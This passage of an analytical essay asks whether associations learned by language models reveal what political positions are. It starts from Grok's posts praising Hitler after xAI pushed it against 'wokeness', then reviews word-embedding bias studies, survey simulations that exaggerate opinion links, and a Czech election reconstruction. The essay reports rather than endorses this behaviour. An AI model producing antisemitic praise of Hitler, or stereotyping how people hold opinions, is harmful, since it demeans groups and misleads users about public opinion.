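Even if researchers knew exactly how a model's attitudes were connected, they would still have to make inferences from the model to its training text, from the text to people, and from people to what is true or right. After the Grok posts, some commentators made all three inferences at once. Cooper started from the antisocial associations that anti-woke training supposedly activates and concluded that, according to a vast statistical representation of English, "that's what anti-wokeness is". Schou, whom Cooper interviewed, said that Musk keeps insisting his project is different from Nazism, and that Grok's answer is "statistically, that's not the case".

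Goedecke wasn't convinced by this kind of argument. In the 1980s, American campaigners accused the fantasy game Dungeons and Dragons of drawing teenagers into Satanism. The game would therefore have been close to "satanic ritual sacrifice" in the language of the time, but it's unclear what moral lesson anyone should draw from that.

### Both arguments, premise by premise

Cooper's argument needs four premises:

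1. xAI pushed Grok away from "wokeness", and this made it praise Hitler.
2. The push had this effect because the two attitudes lie close together in the model.
3. They lie close together in the model because they do in English.
4. What English associates with a position shows what the position is.

The first two are doubtful for reasons specific to Grok. xAI blamed old prompt instructions, and Grok may have copied the hostility of the threads it was replying to.

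Cooper also supports the second premise by arguing that if training in kindness and truthfulness makes chatbots "woke", anti-woke training must teach the opposite. This follows only if opposing wokeness means opposing kindness and truth, which is what the argument was meant to show. Someone can oppose hiring quotas, for example, because they think quotas are unfair.

On the third premise, Schou holds that "there's only one LLM", namely the distribution of natural language. Different models share many associations. Graham and colleagues asked six models from six companies to label the music answers and forced-choice options from their experiments as left- or right-leaning, without showing them the intended labels. The models' labels matched the intended ones in 92% of 3,107 judgements. But the same music data moved GPT-4.1 and Gemma in opposite directions on criminal justice, which is hard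 to explain if both simply reproduce the associations of English.

Goedecke's example challenges the fourth premise. It assumes that the game and the ritual were close in the language of the 1980s, which is plausible, and researchers could check this with text from the period. It also assumes that the game had nothing to do with sacrifice. If both are true, closeness in language can't by itself show what something is.

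Closeness is still informative in this example. A model of 1980s English would have correctly recorded that many people were linking Dungeons and Dragons with satanism. Even denials would have strengthened the association, since "Dungeons and Dragons is not satanic" puts the words side by side.

The objection is also weaker if the association comes from what people write themselves rather than from what others write about them. The game became linked to Satanism through its critics, but anti-woke and antisemitic statements might be linked because the same people post both, which would tell us something about those people. A language model learns to continue text as its writer would, so it could in principle distinguish the two cases. For example, a model trained on text from around 1985 and asked to write as a player from that time would probably describe dice and dragons rather than Satanism.

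Much of the confusion comes from treating four different relations as one:

| Relation between A and B | What would establish it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association in language | texts that mention A also tend to mention B | Dungeons and Dragons and satanic ritual in the 1980s |
| Co-occurrence in persons | people who believe A also tend to believe B | opposition to abortion and to gun control in the US |
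| Logical implication | A can't be true unless B is | "all taxes are unjust" and "income tax is unjust" |
| Moral kinship | A and B are right or wrong for the same reason | denying people the vote because of race and because of sex |

### Word embeddings and the census

Researchers have had real success in reading social facts from text, mostly with word embeddings. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-Like Biases*, measured how much closer a word $w$ lies to one set of words, $A$, than to another, $B$:

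$$s(w) = \text{average of } \cos(w, a) - \text{average of } \cos(w, b)$$

With female words as $A$ and male words as $B$, the scores of 50 occupations correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of US workers in each who were women. When pleasant and unpleasant words were used instead, first names common among white Americans scored as more pleasant than those common among Black Americans.

The first result matches a fact about the labour market, and the second matches a prejudice. Both come from the same formula and the same vectors, and we can't tell from the angles which is which. We know the first is accurate because the researchers compared it with employment statistics.

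Later studies also relied on outside data. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, trained separate embeddings on text from each decade of the twentieth century. They found that the gender associations of occupations changed along with women's share of those jobs in census data. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, built axes such as rich–poor from antonyms to study how books had portrayed social class over the century. They first checked the method against a survey in which Americans rated things like sports and kinds of music by class, race and gender.

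These checks support particular uses of the method. An embedding that gets the gender of nurses and carpenters right could still be wrong about which political views go together. The surveys also measured which things people associate with each other, which doesn't establish whether the same people hold two opinions, because a widespread stereotype can be inaccurate.

### Why language models are harder to read

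The embedding researchers knew which text they had used and when it was written. Most developers of large language models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell whose associations a model has learned, or from which decade.

Training text is also a poor sample of the public. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of simulated attitudes to retirement, repeats a warning that this text comes from people who write in public and contains only what they choose to say there. People who write about politics are probably more interested in it than most, and their opinions may be more consistent.

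Later training adds the preferences of the developers and the people who rate answers. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with American opinion polls. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their finding that models trained on human ratings were closest to liberal, high-income and well-educated respondents. Telling a model to answer as a member of an under-represented group didn't remove the mismatch. An association in a chatbot may therefore come from English as a whole, from a small part of it, or from a few months of training at one company.

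### How well do models predict who believes what?

A model may still have learned which opinions go together in people. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (Ma and Powell, 2025) provides good evidence that models can learn this. Ma and Powell asked 376 American adults how strongly they agreed with 64 statements on topics from climate to public safety. People who wanted the government to prioritise climate change, for example, also tended to think that more guns are bad for society (a correlation of 0.58).

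The researchers then gave GPT-4o a person's answer to one statement and asked it to predict the same person's answer to another. They repeated this for every pair of statements and every possible first answer. The resulting correlations matched the human ones well (0.77). Similar wording explains little of this, because the match was still 0.72 for pairs of statements with little similarity in meaning. GPT-4o has evidently learned something about which answers the same person tends to give, beyond which words appear together.

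GPT-4o was less accurate about the strength of the links. The human correlations ranged from -0.65 to 0.76, while GPT-4o's clustered near -1 and 1. But much of this could come from the method, because each of GPT-4o's correlations rests on only five predictions, one for each possible first answer. Suppose that as the first answer goes from 1 to 5, the predicted second answers are 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. The prediction rises by only 0.6 points per point of the first answer, but the correlation is 0.95, because best guesses lack the scatter of real people's answers.

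Studies that simulate whole populations don't have this problem, and they also find links that are too strong. In the survey simulations by Bang and colleagues, the newest and most capable model, GPT-6.1 Sol, exaggerated the links between unrelated issues most. Its spread of opinion within each party was 41% of the human level. The model answered all the questions together, which may have made its answers more consistent, but the two open models answered them separately and also exaggerated the links.

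Making the answers more random lowers the correlations, but it does so by making each persona inconsistent. Bang and colleagues tried a higher temperature, longer life stories and instructions to avoid stereotypes. With these changes, one model's personas were only 33 to 59% as consistent as real people who answered the same questions ten days apart. Giving each persona some lasting disagreements with its party worked better, and is closer to how real voters differ.

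Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found similar stereotyping in four models, using US data and surveys from 63 countries. Americans' political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' simulated answers. The larger models were no better. According to Neruda and colleagues, earlier work by Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated respondents can match a population's average opinion while varying far too little. Nearly half of the statistical relationships in the simulated data also differed significantly from those in the human data, sometimes in sign.

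A model's associations are a fairly good guide to which opinions go together, but a poor guide to how closely they are linked. Someone who infers a country's politics from a model will tend to see more ideological camps than there are.

### Reconstructing an election

Neruda and colleagues looked for social knowledge in a harder case, the 2021 Czech parliamentary election. They gave four OpenAI models the profiles of 3,880 survey respondents, including age, education, region, income and interest in politics, but no opinions on policy. For each profile $i$, the model estimated how likely the person was to vote and which party $p$ they would choose. The researchers then added up the results:

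$$\text{votes for } p = \sum_i P(\text{voted} \mid i)\;P(p \mid i)$$

The best models' estimates of the parties' vote shares were off by about 2.5 percentage points on average, which is comparable to good pre-election polls. But the models already had a lot of information about the election. GPT-4.1 was off by only 0.5 points when asked directly for the result. The accurate estimates are therefore weak evidence that the models worked out the result from the profiles.

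The relations between parties are more informative, because a list of national results doesn't show them. In GPT-4o's predictions, support for the centre-right coalition SPOLU rose and fell with support for PirSTAN, an alliance of the Pirates and a party of mayors (0.76). Support for PirSTAN and for ANO, the populist party of Andrej Babiš, moved in opposite directions (-0.81). A study that followed real voters found that about 370,000 had moved from PirSTAN to SPOLU late in the campaign, and almost none had moved between PirSTAN and ANO.

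Some of the negative correlation is automatic, because each profile's party probabilities have to add up to 1. The models' training data may also have included articles that describe these blocs. Neruda and colleagues acknowledge that elections are an easy case, because many articles explain who votes for whom. They suggest testing subjects that get less coverage, such as trust in institutions or belief in conspiracy theories. As with the embeddings, researchers needed outside data to show which of the model's associations were accurate.

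### A worked example: economics and race

Suppose training a model on right-leaning economics also moves its answers about race to the right. Are Americans' opinions on the two subjects correlated in the same way?

Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, give a rough figure for how closely people's economic and racial attitudes are correlated. They combined surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries and placed each person on several scales. In the United States, economic and social positions correlated at 0.54, the highest of the 96 countries they tested. The social scale includes acceptance of immigrants, homosexuality and abortion as well as ethnic minorities, so the correlation for racial attitudes alone could be higher or lower.

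Among models, the closest case is Graham and colleagues' Econ-Right, although their tests had no separate category for race. When the researchers asked Econ-Right what it thought about Black people, it attributed the remaining disparities mainly to "acquired skills and preferences rather than ongoing discrimination". This suggests a link, but one answer isn't enough to measure it.

We also can't compare Econ-Right's shifts directly with a correlation. Its answers on criminal justice moved 1.2 times as far as its answers on economics (0.31 compared with 0.26), and a correlation can't exceed 1. The ratio for Econ-Left was only 0.75 (0.18 compared with 0.24), whereas a correlation is the same in both directions.

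A fair comparison would put the same questions to the model and to a national sample. The American National Election Studies, for example, ask about both government spending and racial policy. If the correlation in the sample is $r$, people who are one standard deviation further right on economics are on average $r$ standard deviations further right on race. If fine-tuning made the model answer like a typical person with the economic views it was trained on, we would expect

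$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{race}} / \sigma_{\text{race}}}{\Delta_{\text{economics}} / \sigma_{\text{economics}}} \approx r$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between a right-trained and a left-trained copy of the model, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation among the human respondents. With $r = 0.54$, copies two standard deviations apart on economics should be about 1.1 apart on race.

A ratio close to $r$ would suggest that the model had learned which opinions go together among Americans, especially if the match held for many pairs of topics. A much higher ratio would fit the exaggeration in the simulated surveys. If the ratio were near zero despite a strong correlation in people, safety training might be keeping the racial answers from changing, or the model might never have learned the link. Terry's sports teams may be an example, since the expected regional politics didn't appear. A strong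 link in the model but not in people would suggest an association that exists only in language, as with Dungeons and Dragons.

In each case the survey, rather than the model, would tell us about Americans.

### Changing a model is not like persuading a person

This comparison is between differences among people and changes in one model. The political scientist Philip Converse drew this distinction in 1964 between static constraint, which means that we can predict one of a person's opinions from another, and dynamic constraint, which means that when one opinion changes, the others change too.

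People show much less of the second. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2022) ran experiments that changed people's minds on one issue and then asked about others. According to the corrected figures in the article's *Errata*, the average effect on the other issues was -1.7% of the effect on the original issue, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only nine of 144 tests showed a significant change on another issue. Even members of the political elite, whose opinions fit together much better than other people's, changed their minds one issue at a time.

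Coppock and Green mention one exception, a study in which conversations about transgender rights also changed opinions on gay rights. But *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* (Keskintürk, 2025) describes dynamic constraint as "regularly tested, and rarely found", and adds that most researchers leave their failed attempts unpublished.

Models behave quite differently, as Econ-Right's broad shifts showed. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) found that when interaction strengthened one of a model's important beliefs, a related belief also strengthened, but an unimportant belief stayed fairly stable.

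Fine-tuning a model is therefore more like replacing one voter with another than like persuading a voter. This fits the idea that training changes which speaker the model imitates. The comparison isn't exact, because the experiments used short arguments and fine-tuning is a much stronger intervention. Still, spillover in a model is a poor guide to what would happen if a campaign persuaded people to support lower taxes. Going by these experiments, their views on race would probably stay the same.

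### From what people believe to what is right

If a survey found that most people who call themselves anti-woke hold antisemitic views, that would be an important fact about those people, but it wouldn't show that opposing diversity training commits anyone to antisemitism. American conservatives tend to oppose both abortion and gun control, but neither position follows from the other.

Comparing countries helps to show whether opinions go together because of logic or because of local politics. If right-wing economic views implied social conservatism, we would expect the two to go together in most places. But the median correlation across Ibrahim and colleagues' 96 countries was 0.01, and in Hungary it was -0.16. People often fail to see what follows from their own beliefs, so this doesn't strictly rule out an implication, but the way parties combine issues in each country seems a better explanation.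 In the ten countries where the two clearly went together, the correlation was 0.12 among the people least interested in politics and 0.28 among the most interested. Coppock and Green suggest that elites may hold consistent opinions partly because others criticise them when they don't.

A model trained mostly on American text could apply the American combination of opinions to other countries' politics. Econ-Right moved 0.23 to the right on questions about non-Western politics, although the judge's single left–right scale may have contributed. Translating the questions doesn't solve the problem. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which compared simulated respondents with Lithuanian data, warns that scores from two languages may not be comparable even for people. Comparing models' scores is harder still because models learned mainly from English.

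A model's associations are even less able to establish that two things are morally alike. In the newspapers of a slaveholding society, the word "abolitionist" might well have appeared close to "fanatic" and "criminal". The associations in a model trained on those newspapers would have reflected how their writers saw abolitionism. Finding out whether the writers were right would have required examining the arguments about slavery.

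Researchers could test a version of Cooper's claim, that people who post against wokeness also post antisemitic material more often than other people do. Neruda and colleagues recommend using models to suggest hypotheses and then testing them with other data. Grok's posts may be a reason to investigate this hypothesis, but researchers would have to test it by studying what people post.
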